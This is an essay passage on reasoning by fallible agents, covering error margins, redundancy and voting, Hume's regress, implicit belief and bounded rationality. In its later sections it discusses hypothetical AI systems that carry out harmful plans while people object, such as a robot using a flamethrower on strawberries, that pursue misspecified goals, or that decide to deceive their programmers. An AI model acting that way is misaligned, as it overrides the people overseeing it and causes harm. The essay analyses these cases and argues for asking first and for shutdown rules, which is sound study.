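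The size of the margin depends on how uncertain the journey time is. If the standard deviation were 5 minutes, the best margin would be only 14 minutes. For a person, some of the uncertainty comes from her own planning. Suppose she underestimates the average journey time by 30 minutes on one trip in ten, and can't tell which trips those are. Her best margin is then about 44 minutes, and her errors enter the calculation in the same way as heavy traffic.

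Yudkowsky adds that people have a reason to fix their margin in advance that a machine might not share. Someone who recalculates how long she needs while tempted to spend five more minutes on email will probably miss her flight. A fixed rule protects her from that later judgement. An ideal agent can recalculate at any time because temptation doesn't distort its estimates.

### One Bayesian or several

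In an internet forum discussion about whether to doubt Bayesianism itself, one person suggested keeping a population of Bayesians in one head. They would have different priors and core assumptions and would vote on what to do, and those whose beliefs worked badly would die out. Someone replied that a true Bayesian is already a perfect reasoner, so one would be enough. Another objection was that if Bayesian updating is flawed, every member would share the flaw.

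The reply is right about computation. Two ideal agents with the same prior and the same evidence always agree, so a second opinion adds nothing. But the suggestion was about priors, and a population with different priors can seem to help. For example, one member might consider only biases of 0.3 and 0.8 for a coin, while another considers only a fair coin.

But a single agent can do everything this population does. Suppose the two members start with equal weight, and after each toss we multiply each member's weight by the probability it gave to the result. Their weighted average forecast then equals that of a single Bayesian that began with 50% for a fair coin and 25% for each of the other two biases. Members lose influence for bad predictions just as hypotheses do. Someone who has forgotten that coins can be fair would benefit from such a population only if one of its members had considered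 that possibility.

### Three calculations and a vote

A person who gets 1% of her calculations wrong can do each one three times and go with the majority. If the errors are independent and p is the chance of an error, exactly two of the three are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability at most

3p² − 2p³

which is about 0.03% when p is 1%. In practice the vote does a little better, because two wrong answers often differ from each other, and then she knows that something has gone wrong.

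But the errors may have a common cause. Suppose a tenth of them come from a misprint in the figures, which makes every repetition wrong. The chance of an error in a single calculation is still 1%, but voting helps much less.

| Number of calculations | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

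Repetition cannot bring the last column below 0.1%, the chance of a misprint. The doctor's 90% may also be an error that repetition would not reveal. If she confuses the chance that an ill patient tests positive with the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill, she will get 90% every time. She is more likely to find the error by switching methods and counting what happens to 1,000 patients.

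Different people can share errors too. Engineers have proposed having several teams write the same program independently, then taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on them. The individual programs were very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independent faults would predict. Voting may still be worthwhile, but multiplying the programs' separate failure rates will overestimate its reliability.

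### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

So far the person who counts the votes has made no errors. von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, drops this assumption. Suppose three lines in a machine should all carry the same signal, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A component reads the lines and passes on the majority signal, but with probability ε it malfunctions and passes on the opposite. Its output is wrong with probability

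ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each voting component errs 1% of the time (ε = 1%) and the lines are wrong 20% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error rate to 11%. Voting again on three such outputs reduces it to 4.4%, a third round reduces it to 1.6%, and with further rounds it settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last voting component is wrong that often. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting raises the error rate towards 50%.

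Three-way voting throughout a machine also requires many more components. In the construction von Neumann uses for his proof, the number of components roughly triples with each step of a calculation, and each component has to fail less than 0.73% of the time. For a calculation with 160 steps in sequence, the machine would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components as it would without voting, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

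His better method sends each signal along a bundle of many lines. If at least 93% of the lines are active, the signal means "yes", and if at most 7% are active, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each logical operation, extra components push a mostly active bundle closer to fully active and a mostly inactive one closer to fully inactive. This works if each component fails less than about 1.07% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in only a few operations out of ten billion.

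Von Neumann gave the example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, which would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for an average of eight hours between errors. He thought this impractical with the technology of his day, though perhaps not for a nervous system, whose components are much smaller.

This method, too, is vulnerable because it relies on errors being independent. It assumes that faulty lines are scattered at random through each bundle, so von Neumann shuffled the lines between stages. Without shuffling, an error in a circuit with feedback can return to the component it came from and persist. He also assumed that a component's chance of failing is always the same, whatever its inputs and history, which he called unrealistic.

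### When the parts disagree about the vote

Voting becomes harder still if a faulty part can report different results to different listeners. Computer scientists illustrate this with Byzantine generals who surround a city and have to agree, by messages alone, whether to attack or retreat. Suppose one of three generals favours attacking, another favours retreating, and the third is a traitor who tells the first "attack" and the second "retreat". Each loyal general counts a two-to-one majority for his own preference, so one attacks and the other retreats. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that coping with t traitors takes at least 3t + 1 generals, which means four generals for one traitor. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, a loyal majority is enough.

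*Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) applies this result to belief. The result covers faulty processors as well as traitors, and the "processors" can be successive states of one system. Miller argues that a person who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets different totals is in the same position as two friends who disagree about it. If the totals are $60 and $66, nothing in them shows which is wrong. Settling on $63 would assume that both are wrong by amounts that exactly cancel. Two attempts are too few to locate the error, though more could help.

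Miller concludes that no agent with uncorrected faults of this kind is ideally rational, so the ideal is not a standard for people. A person who suspects her reasoning is impaired should decline to bet, whereas the ideal agent always has a price at which it would bet.

Three attempts can be enough for a person to guard against one error, though the comparison with the generals may suggest that she always needs four. If she writes three totals side by side, she sees the same three numbers each time she looks, and she can reject one wrong total because the other two agree. A fourth attempt matters only when an error can also affect how one part of the process passes its result to another. Miller notes that this can happen, since someone who can misread a line while adding up a bill can also misread the total while reporting it. A person who relies on her memory of earlier attempts runs a similar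 risk.

### Does every check need another check?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that checking oneself consistently would destroy all belief. He observed that merchants arrange their accounts so that errors come to light, rather than relying only on their accountants' skill. Any judgement should therefore allow for how reliable the person making it is. But her estimate of her own reliability is another judgement that might be wrong, so she has to allow for that too. Hume thought each allowance would weaken the original belief a little further, until nothing was left.

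Someone who is 90% sure that a total is right might reason that such estimates are right only 90% of the time, and lower her confidence to 81%. Repeating this reasoning lowers it to 73%, and after 22 rounds it is below 10%.

But the multiplication assumes that a total is wrong whenever the estimate of its reliability is wrong. If an accountant's totals are right 90% of the time, her estimate of 90% already allows for her errors. Suppose she is unsure of this figure and thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. The chance that this total is right is still 90%, the average of the two. Lowering her confidence merely because she is unsure of the estimate would count the same doubt twice. She should lower it only if reviewing the estimate gives her some reason to think it was too high on average.

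Even if every round did lower her confidence, it wouldn't have to reach zero. Suppose her confidence starts at 100%, and the first round takes away 10% of it, the second 1% of what is left, the third 0.1%, and so on forever. It then stays above 89%. Hume's conclusion holds only if the doubts don't shrink too quickly, and he gives no good reason to expect that they won't.

Hume is right that every judgement used in checking could itself be checked. A person who has checked her total three times relies on her eyesight, and if she has her eyes tested, she relies on the optician. She has to stop somewhere, and an error in something she hasn't checked can spoil every check at once, like the misprint. This limits her confidence, but the limit may be very close to certainty. Hume didn't expect anyone to lose all belief, because he thought people can no more stop judging than stop breathing.

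### Cheap search and one thorough check

An agent with limited computing power can't check everything thoroughly, so it has to decide what to check. Yudkowsky proposes a quick procedure for inventing plans and a more thorough one for checking the plan the agent settles on. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 plans, and a quick look at a plan takes 1 unit of computation while working out its wider consequences takes 100. Checking every plan thoroughly would take 100,000 units, while a quick look at each and a thorough check of the chosen plan would take 1,100.

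The proposal has four layers. The agent looks for obvious problems while it invents plans, then reviews the finished plan as a whole. It also checks how far ahead it needs to look, which depends on whether an action could have large or irreversible effects. Finally, it checks whether the consequences it foresees are bad. People easily recognize that dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window needs much more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, but Yudkowsky warns that a machine might be far worse at this. If it wrongly classes dropping the refrigerator as trivial, it won't look far enough ahead to foresee hitting someone on the pavement, even if it understands gravity and cares about people.

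A thorough final check can reject a bad plan, but it can't recover a good one that the quick search discarded. If the search ignored side effects, every plan it kept may have bad ones. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that considering something after forming the plan only partly makes up for not considering it earlier. The check may also rely on the same knowledge as the search. An agent that doesn't know that falling objects injure people will approve the refrigerator plan at every layer.

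Yudkowsky described another gap he called autonomic blindness. Suppose a program would stop to think before erasing a large part of its memory, but makes a million tiny decisions that each erase a small block. Each decision is too small to trigger a check, so the program never examines their total effect. He doubted that an AI capable of harming anyone would have this problem, but didn't think it was safe to assume so. His suggested remedies included sampling small decisions at random to look for unexpected patterns, and making the system perform its real-world actions one at a time. The system didn't exist, so he had no measurements of how well any of the layers would work.

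### Repairing an old miscalculation

Pruss (2021), in *Is it permissible to fix cognitive mistakes?*, argues that it is surprisingly hard for a Bayesian to justify correcting an error that a check has found. He imagines someone who updates on a piece of evidence, miscalculates, and by luck ends up with credences that are still coherent. If she later switches to the credences she should have had, she changes her mind without conditioning on new evidence about the world. Bayesians forbid such changes, so the correction seems to break their rules a second time.

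This applies to the doctor who gives a patient with a positive result a 90% chance of being ill, which would have been right if her prior had been 50% instead of 10%. A subjective Bayesian who thinks any coherent prior is acceptable has no objection to the 90% itself. On this view, her only fault was how she reached it, and going back to the figure her 10% prior supports would be another departure from Bayesian updating. Pruss thinks she obviously should go back, and counts this against subjective Bayesianism.

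An objective Bayesian, who holds that some coherent priors are wrong, can say that the doctor should give up her 90% credence if no permissible prior could have led to it. Pruss compares such a credence to stolen property, which should be returned however it was acquired. He therefore suggests letting people break the rule of conditioning to reach credences that a permissible prior could have produced. But if only one prior is permissible, any given person is very unlikely to have started with it, so correcting her latest mistake would replace one set of wrong credences with another that may be no closer to the right ones. If many priors are permissible, she needs to be confident that hers was one of them and that none of them would support the mistaken result. Pruss concludes that a repair makes sense only if people's original priors are not too far from acceptable ones.

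Pruss also notes that the usual betting argument for conditioning counts against the repair. Suppose the doctor pays 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is ill, then corrects her credence and sells the ticket for 50 cents. She is certain to lose 40 cents. But half of such patients are ill, so she would also lose 40 cents on average if she kept the ticket. The miscalculation caused the loss, and until she corrects it, she will keep buying tickets at 90 cents. In the clinic, where she knows the frequencies, the betting argument is a poor reason to keep the error.

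Correcting a mistake may also count as ordinary learning, because a limited agent can learn from a calculation as it would from a medical test. When the doctor finds her slip, she learns something new about the calculation that gave her 90%, and she can condition on it. She can do this only if she had some doubt about her arithmetic from the start, as most people do.

Checking its own work doesn't help an agent that is ideal except for one slip. The agent already knows what it believed before, what evidence it received, and everything that follows from these facts, so reviewing the calculation gives it nothing new to condition on. If it conditions correctly from then on, it will keep the error until evidence about the patient happens to correct it.

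## Acting on implicit and on explicit beliefs

A doctor may admit that she sometimes miscalculates, and a minute later prescribe a dangerous drug without rechecking her calculation. Her admission expresses an explicit belief, which she represents to herself and can state or use in reasoning. When she prescribes the drug, she takes for granted that this particular calculation is right, although the thought may never have crossed her mind. Beliefs that a person holds without representing them are implicit. The term can mean either what a person's explicit beliefs entail or what she takes for granted when she acts.

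### What a person's beliefs entail

The first sense comes from attempts to describe reasoners who are not logically omniscient. In the standard model, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, a person believes whatever is true in every possible world that she has not ruled out. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient takes a blood thinner, and that anyone who takes a blood thinner needs a lower dose of a certain painkiller. The patient needs the lower dose in every world where both claims are true, so in Hintikka's model the doctor believes that he needs it, even if she has never connected the two claims.

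In Levesque's (1984) *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, a person has a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes every logical consequence of the explicit ones. The doctor believes only implicitly that her patient needs the lower dose.

Levesque replaces possible worlds with situations so that the doctor's explicit beliefs don't spread to all their consequences. A situation can leave a claim undecided or support both the claim and its denial. For example, a situation could support both "he takes a blood thinner" and "he does not take a blood thinner". The rule about doses amounts to "either he does not take a blood thinner or he needs the lower dose", so the denial is enough to satisfy it. This situation can therefore support both of the doctor's explicit beliefs without supporting the conclusion that he needs the lower dose. Since explicit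 belief requires support in every situation she has not ruled out, she can hold the two beliefs and lack the third. Contradictory situations don't have to be possible, because they are used only to represent a failure to connect two facts.

Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* adds a condition of awareness. Roughly, someone must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. According to Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, the standard view is now that an explicit belief is an implicit belief accompanied by awareness. This works well for a doctor who has never heard of blood thinners, but less well for one who understands the question about the dose and hasn't connected the facts. The second doctor is aware of the claim and her beliefs entail it, so by this definition she already believes it explicitly. Saying that she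 becomes aware of a claim only when she works it out would make "awareness" another name for what we wanted to explain. Giordani also finds the standard view unsatisfactory and proposes a different semantics.

### What conduct takes for granted

The second sense goes back to Ramsey, who remarked that whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run. A passenger may be thinking about lunch on her way there, but her walk makes sense only if she gives some credence to the train's running. On Ramsey's and Savage's approach, we should look for that credence in her choices.

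A single choice usually reveals only a range of credences. If walking to the station loses the passenger 1 unit of utility and catching the train gains her 20, walking is worthwhile whenever her credence that she will catch it is above 5%. An observer who sees her set out can conclude only that her credence is above 5%, and even that assumes that she maximises expected utility and that he has her utilities right. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient may think illness likely, or may think it unlikely but dread leaving it untreated. Savage could separate beliefs from utilities only by assuming, among other things, that the value of a result doesn't depend on which state of the world is true.

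A person can act on assumptions that directly contradict her explicit beliefs, whereas nothing those beliefs entail can contradict them if they are consistent with one another.

### Why the ideal agent has one set of beliefs

An ideal Bayesian agent's explicit beliefs, the beliefs they entail and the beliefs its actions presuppose are all the same. The agent knows its credences and everything they entail, and it always acts on them. An observer who knew the agent's utilities could find its credence in rain by asking, by calculating it from other credences the agent had stated, or by offering a series of bets, and all three methods would give the same number.

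A limited agent can't store a credence for every claim. At best it has something like a program that spends some time on a claim and produces a number, and different questions can trigger different calculations. A person might say 2% when asked how likely a serious flood is next year, but 3% when asked about an earthquake that causes a serious flood next year, because she can picture it. Her first answer entails that the second probability is at most 2%, so her explicit belief conflicts with an implicit one. She may never notice, since people aren't normally asked both questions.

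The doctor also lacks the time to consult her explicit beliefs before every act, so habits guide much of what she does. Suppose she stopped rechecking her sums years ago, when they were simple and she got one in 10,000 wrong. Her sums are harder now, and if asked she would say that she gets one in 100 wrong. But she still does not recheck them, as if her error rate were one in 10,000. She cannot observe all her habits either, so she may honestly misstate the assumptions she acts on.

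The idea that people implicitly believe whatever their explicit beliefs entail also fails when those explicit beliefs conflict. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a person with a single contradiction among her explicit beliefs would implicitly believe that the moon is made of cheese. Most people with contradictory beliefs don't believe anything like that.

### A street and a railway

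In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees apart, so the third would be false.

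Lewis said that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and that he acted on different ones on different occasions. One fragment included the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and none contained all three beliefs, so he never believed the contradiction and nothing absurd followed. When he brought the fragments together, his beliefs changed at once, and he concluded that both lines ran roughly northeast–southwest. By the retraction test he had been making a mistake all along, because he took back his earlier beliefs about the directions without any new evidence about Princeton.

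Fagin and Halpern also developed a logic of local reasoning for cases like this. In their logic, an agent has several clusters of beliefs, which may contradict one another, and draws conclusions within one cluster at a time.

Elga and the philosopher Agustín Rayo argue that to predict what someone will do, we need to know both what information she has and which of it is available to her for which task. They propose recording this in a table. Suppose someone has to name an English word that ends in "mt". She may be unable to think of one, even though she has spelled "dreamt" correctly for years and would instantly agree that it is such a word. A table in their style might describe her and Lewis as follows.

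| Task | Information available for it |
|---|---|
| Say whether "dreamt" is a word that ends in "mt" | That it is |
| Name a word that ends in "mt" | None that helps |
| Spell "dreamt" in a letter | Its last letters are "mt" |
| Find the way along Nassau Street | The street runs east–west |
| Find the way along the railway | The railway runs north–south |

The table makes it unnecessary to ask whether she *really* knows that "dreamt" ends in "mt". She has the information for two of the tasks but not for the other. A table for the ideal agent would list everything it knows in every row.

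The table describes limited agents better than a simple division into explicit and implicit beliefs does, because two explicit beliefs can be as disconnected as Lewis's were. But a table with enough rows could describe any behaviour, so it explains something only if we can predict the entries for new tasks from those for old ones.

### A plan with a 5% chance of a flaw

The gap between stated and acted-on belief is most dangerous when the belief concerns the agent's own reasoning. Suppose an agent compares several plans and computes that the best of them will yield 10, while doing nothing would yield 0. If someone asks whether this computation could be wrong, the agent answers that there is a 5% chance of a flaw. If there is a flaw, the plan will yield −500. The expected value of the plan is

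0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−500) = 9.5 − 25 = −15.5

Doing nothing is better by the agent's own figures. But its designers built it to execute whichever plan has the highest computed value, and this plan's computed value is 10, so the agent goes ahead with it.

If the chance of a flaw is p, the plan's expected value is 10(1 − p) − 500p, or 10 − 510p, which is positive only when p is below 1/51, or about 2%. An observer who assumed that the agent was maximising expected utility would therefore infer that its credence in a flaw was below 2%. If the possible loss were 50,000, the agent would still go ahead, and the observer would have to infer a credence below about 0.02%. The agent ignores the loss however large it is, so only a credence of zero would fit its conduct in every such case. In the terms of Elga and Rayo's table, the 5% is available to the agent when it answers questions about its reliability,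 but not when it chooses a plan.

Even a 5% chance of error may be too low an estimate for the plan that the agent selects. Suppose it computes values for 100 plans, that 5% of its computations contain a flaw, and that half of the flawed ones produce a figure higher than any correct one. The chance that at least one of the 100 contains such an error is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. In that case, the agent picks a plan because of an error. Decision analysts use the term "optimiser's curse" for this tendency of the best-looking option to turn out worse than expected. An agent that knew how often its computations went wrong in general could still be far too confident in the plan it selects.

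### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for cases like this. They were concerned with expert reports on possible catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report supplies only the probability of X if A is true, while its readers want the probability of X, which is

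P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the chance of a catastrophe at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

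The same step works for expected utility. Whatever an act a might lead to, its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities with and without a sound computation:

EU(a) = P(A) × EU(a | A) + P(not A) × EU(a | not A)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−500) = −15.5, as before. The agent's planner outputs only EU(a | A), and the agent acts on it as if it were EU(a).

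To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The chance that all three are sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculations are correct. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic, but not vastly better, and consider one error per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. At that rate, an argument with 50 simple steps has nearly a 5% chance of containing a calculation error, in addition to any chance that its theory or model is inadequate.

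The right decision also depends on what will happen if the argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues note is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. In the plan example, I assumed that every flaw leads to −500. If nine in ten flaws were harmless and the plan still yielded 10 despite them, the chance of disaster would be 0.5%, the expected value would be about 7.5, and the agent would be right to go ahead.

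If the report is flawed, the catastrophe could be more or less likely than it claims, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a blog essay, makes the same point about a model that gives a politician 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning an election. Anyone who distrusts the model should move back towards the credence she would have had without it, perhaps 50%. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, her credence in a win should be about 99.5%. The essay gives a lottery with a billion entrants as an exception. One entrant's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works don't raise it, because a rigged lottery is no more likely to favour him than anyone else.

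The formula changes nothing for the ideal agent, because its credences already include any doubts it has about theories and models. A limited agent has to apply the formula deliberately, and the 5% it puts in is itself the result of fallible reasoning. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since that would take a further, higher-level argument. But as with Hume's accountant, being unsure of the 5% doesn't by itself make a flaw more probable, and even a crude estimate is better than treating the chance of a flaw as zero.

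### Does acting require a belief in one's own infallibility?

Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that a family of predictions about AI assumes an agent like the one with the flawed plan. In the scenario of the title, designers program an extremely intelligent machine to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whatever they say. Loosemore thinks such a machine would have to follow what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, the machine can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong once it has reached a conclusion, even when the evidence suggests that it has.

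Yet the machine would know that it was fallible because, for example, its abstract concepts fit the world imperfectly, its probabilities contain errors, and it had to cut its searches short for lack of time. Loosemore concludes that the machine's design contains a contradiction that no coherent intelligence could tolerate. He predicts that the machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

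In a forum discussion of the paper, he gave a simpler example. A robot gardener's goal is to pick strawberries, and its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The robot knows that this will leave smears of charcoal, and people in the kitchen are shouting at it to stop. He argued that if the robot carries on, it acts as though its planner is always right, and that this counts as an implicit belief.

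One participant replied that every agent has to rely on its best reasoning at the time and would avoid any mistake it could foresee. An agent that knows it will sometimes make mistakes might shut itself down, or it might work out that trying something is better than doing nothing, even allowing for the risk of a mistake. It can also wait, think longer or ask for advice, but it needs some reasoning to choose among these options.

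The reply is right that acting despite a known risk of error doesn't commit anyone to infallibility. If a flaw in the plan caused a loss of 100 instead of 500, the expected value would be 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and an agent with a 5% credence in a flaw should go ahead, just as an agent with zero credence in a flaw would. To tell the two apart, we would have to raise the loss and see whether the agent stopped.

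But this defends an agent that includes its estimate of its own errors in the decision, and Loosemore was attacking one that leaves it out. He is right that such an agent fails by its own lights. He is also right about the shouting, which is evidence. Suppose people object to 90% of flawed plans and to 10% of sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 32%, and silence lowers it to about 0.6%. With a possible loss of 500, an agent that asks first and drops the plan if anyone objects has an expected value of

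0.95 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.1 × (−500) = 8.55 − 2.5 = 6.05

Doing nothing yields 0, and going ahead without asking yields −15.5. An agent that accounted for its own fallibility would therefore have a strong reason to ask, provided that asking had little downside.

Loosemore's claim about a contradiction is weaker. The agent asserts "my reasoning may be wrong", which contradicts "my reasoning is always right", but the second statement is our description of how the agent behaves, not something it asserts. Lewis had three explicit beliefs that couldn't all be true, and he still walked around Princeton without difficulty. A machine could likewise keep an accurate record of its errors that its planner never uses. It would fix this mismatch only if some part of it compared the record with the planner and could change the planner, and its designer might not have provided such a part.

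Other participants pointed out that a machine may also have goals that its designers didn't intend. A robot that wants edible strawberries and uses a flamethrower has made a mistake. But if the goal its designers wrote counts charcoal as picked strawberries, the plan may be flawless by that standard. The robot would then learn from the protests what its designers had wanted, but this would give it no reason to want the same. Similarly, people can learn that their appetites evolved because they led to children, and still use contraception. This is the same problem as the typing error in the clinic's losses, and the agent wouldn't correct it however much it doubted its own reasoning.

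### Rules that override the calculation

Some failures of reasoning also affect a person's estimate of how likely they are to be wrong. For these cases, Yudkowsky recommends in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) rules that a person keeps even when breaking them seems right. His example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because if the murder seems right, you are far more likely to be mistaken than correct. He argues that such a rule makes sense when violations are more likely to be mistaken than correct.

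The reasoning is the same as for a positive test at the clinic. Suppose that breaking a certain rule is right in 10 of every 10,000 situations in which someone considers it. She judges it right to break the rule in 9 of those 10, and also in 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. So when she concludes that she should break the rule, she is right only about 8% of the time, although her judgement is 99% accurate overall.

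Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect many mistaken approvals. People "run on corrupted hardware", so robbing a bank for the greater good may appeal to them for reasons they don't notice. Some kinds of act also occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways that the person's model of the situation left out. He thinks self-deception is the clearest example, since someone who has deceived herself no longer knows enough to estimate the harm it may do her.

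He then raises the objection that someone who knows all this can include it in her calculation and break the rule if that still comes out best. With the figures above, she would put in the 8% and usually keep the rule, so she wouldn't seem to need an injunction. Yudkowsky replies that reasoning about one's reasoning can be corrupted too. Suppose temptation leads her to believe that she wrongly approves of violations only once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100. She will then calculate that she is right about 90% of the time and break the rule, after what looks to her like a careful check. A rule she adopted beforehand doesn't depend on that figure, so it still protects her, as a fixed margin protects a traveller who is tempted to finish her email.

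Yudkowsky sketches a similar rule for an unfinished AI system. If the system ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right, it should shut down automatically, without recalculating. The current system can infer that a later version that reached this decision would probably have malfunctioned, and that the malfunction would probably also lead it to decide against shutting down. He admitted that he had not worked out the mathematics of a system that would keep such a rule while rewriting itself.

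Counting mistaken and correct violations leaves out how much each matters, as we saw when comparing error rates with losses at the clinic. If a mistaken violation does as much harm as a correct one does good, she should keep the rule whenever she is right less than half of the time. If a correct violation does 20 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, she should break the rule whenever she is right more than 1 time in 21, or about 5%, so being right 8% of the time is enough. Yudkowsky gives an example of a hard case. In the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three companions boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink a cargo of heavy water bound for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman discovered them but let them be because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. The sinking killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky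 can't bring himself to condemn the decision, and says he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every possible circumstance.

The ideal agent has no use for injunctions of this sort, since temptation doesn't affect it.

### Which belief to act on

When a limited agent's statements and conduct conflict, either may be the better guide. The agent with the flawed plan should act on its stated 5%. But suppose an experienced nurse, going by a printed chart, says that a patient has a 2% chance of deteriorating, yet keeps returning to his bedside. She may be responding to signs that she has learned to recognise but can't describe, and it might be unwise to talk her out of checking on him.

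A participant in another forum debate argued more generally for trusting judgement like hers. Most of our beliefs come from brain processes we can't inspect. We catch balls and cross roads using physical estimates that no one could write down, and these must be accurate on average or we would soon be injured. In his view, a number from a formal procedure describes the output of that procedure, so it is a fallacy to attach it to a belief formed in another way. Discarding the belief in favour of the number is often worse, he said, because the formal model may leave out most of what the brain took into account.

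In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky argues for writing down one's probabilities and utilities. He grants that the theorems behind expected utility don't require it, and he doubts that real people act *as if* they had probabilities and utilities. Others can examine explicit probabilities. Two people who disagree about a policy can find out whether they expect different results or want different things, and a record of forecasts shows over time whose probabilities deserve trust. Explicit numbers also help where feelings are insensitive to scale, as when helping 12,000 people seems no more important than helping 10,000.

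Karnofsky suggests estimating your credence in an event by imagining a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. He would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, nor sell one for $20, which puts his credence between 20% and 80%. The exercise turns a disposition to act into a stated probability, but it works only as well as a person can predict her own choices.

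Karnofsky acknowledges that some good reasons are hard to turn into predictions, such as a feeling that an organisation with an unusual structure will run into some unknown kind of trouble. He adds that people say 1% or 10% about things they consider almost impossible, because they hesitate to go lower, and then end up devoting a lot of effort to those things. He calls the approach an early-stage idea with a thin track record.

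A forum essay responding to him questions whether the ideal agent supports the practice at all. Someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, or what cards are in a deck, would gain little by assigning probabilities based on her confused picture of the game. She should first ask what the game is. The ideal agent never faces this choice because it starts with a complete list of possibilities. According to the economic theory of the second best, meeting one more condition for an ideal result can make matters worse if other conditions remain unmet. Similarly, a person who assigns probabilities as the ideal agent does, but without its complete list, may do worse than if she assigned none.

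The objection is sound, but it applies to unstated judgement too. A newcomer's instincts about poker are no better than her numerical estimates. The nurse's instincts deserve trust because she has watched thousands of patients and soon found out what happened to each. Someone who makes explicit forecasts deserves trust for the same sort of reason. If both have a record on similar cases, we can follow the one with the better record. The planner's conduct had no such record. Its designers had never connected its estimate of its own errors to its choices.

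An agent can often do better still by using both, treating the unstated judgement as evidence. At the clinic, a patient with one positive and one negative test has a 10% chance of being ill, which is below the treatment threshold of 18%. Suppose that among such patients, the nurse is uneasy about 60% of those who are ill and 20% of those who are healthy. Her unease then raises the chance of illness to 25%, so the clinic should treat the patient. The clinic can use her unease even if she can't explain it, but only if she hasn't seen the test results. Otherwise it would count them twice.

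## What counts as a mistake for a limited agent

Staff at a busy clinic may have to decide about a patient before they have time to combine the nurse's unease with the test results. If they send home someone whom the ideal agent would have treated on the same information, they have made a mistake according to premise 1 of the argument in the first section. That seems harsh, because they had no time to do better.

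We could judge a limited agent by how far its choice is from the ideal agent's, by how far its way of choosing falls short of the best program its hardware could run, or by whether it would take the choice back after more thought. These standards can disagree. Suppose a chess player with ten seconds left makes a move that loses by force 20 moves later. The move is a mistake compared with the ideal agent's choice, because the ideal agent would have foreseen the loss. Compared with the best program, it is a mistake only if her brain could have used a method that does better on average when time is short. Whether she would take the move back depends on how much more thought she gets. She might still be content with it after another ten seconds, but not after an evening with a chess engine.

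### From the best act to the best program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, arrive at the best-program standard by finding fault with three others. They start with perfect rationality, the standard that the ideal agent meets. Let f be a rule that assigns an action to everything an agent might have perceived so far. Let V(f, E) be the average utility of following that rule in a range of environments E, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent follows

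f_opt = the rule f with the highest V(f, E)

This definition allows rules that no machine could follow in time. A weaker standard, calculative rationality, requires only that a program eventually output the action that would have been best when it started computing. A chess program could meet this standard by searching every line of play to the end, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time.

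Under metalevel rationality, which I. J. Good called type II rationality, an agent makes each decision using the computations that lead to the best result after accounting for the time and other resources they use. But finding those computations also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian note that doing so is often harder than solving the original problem.

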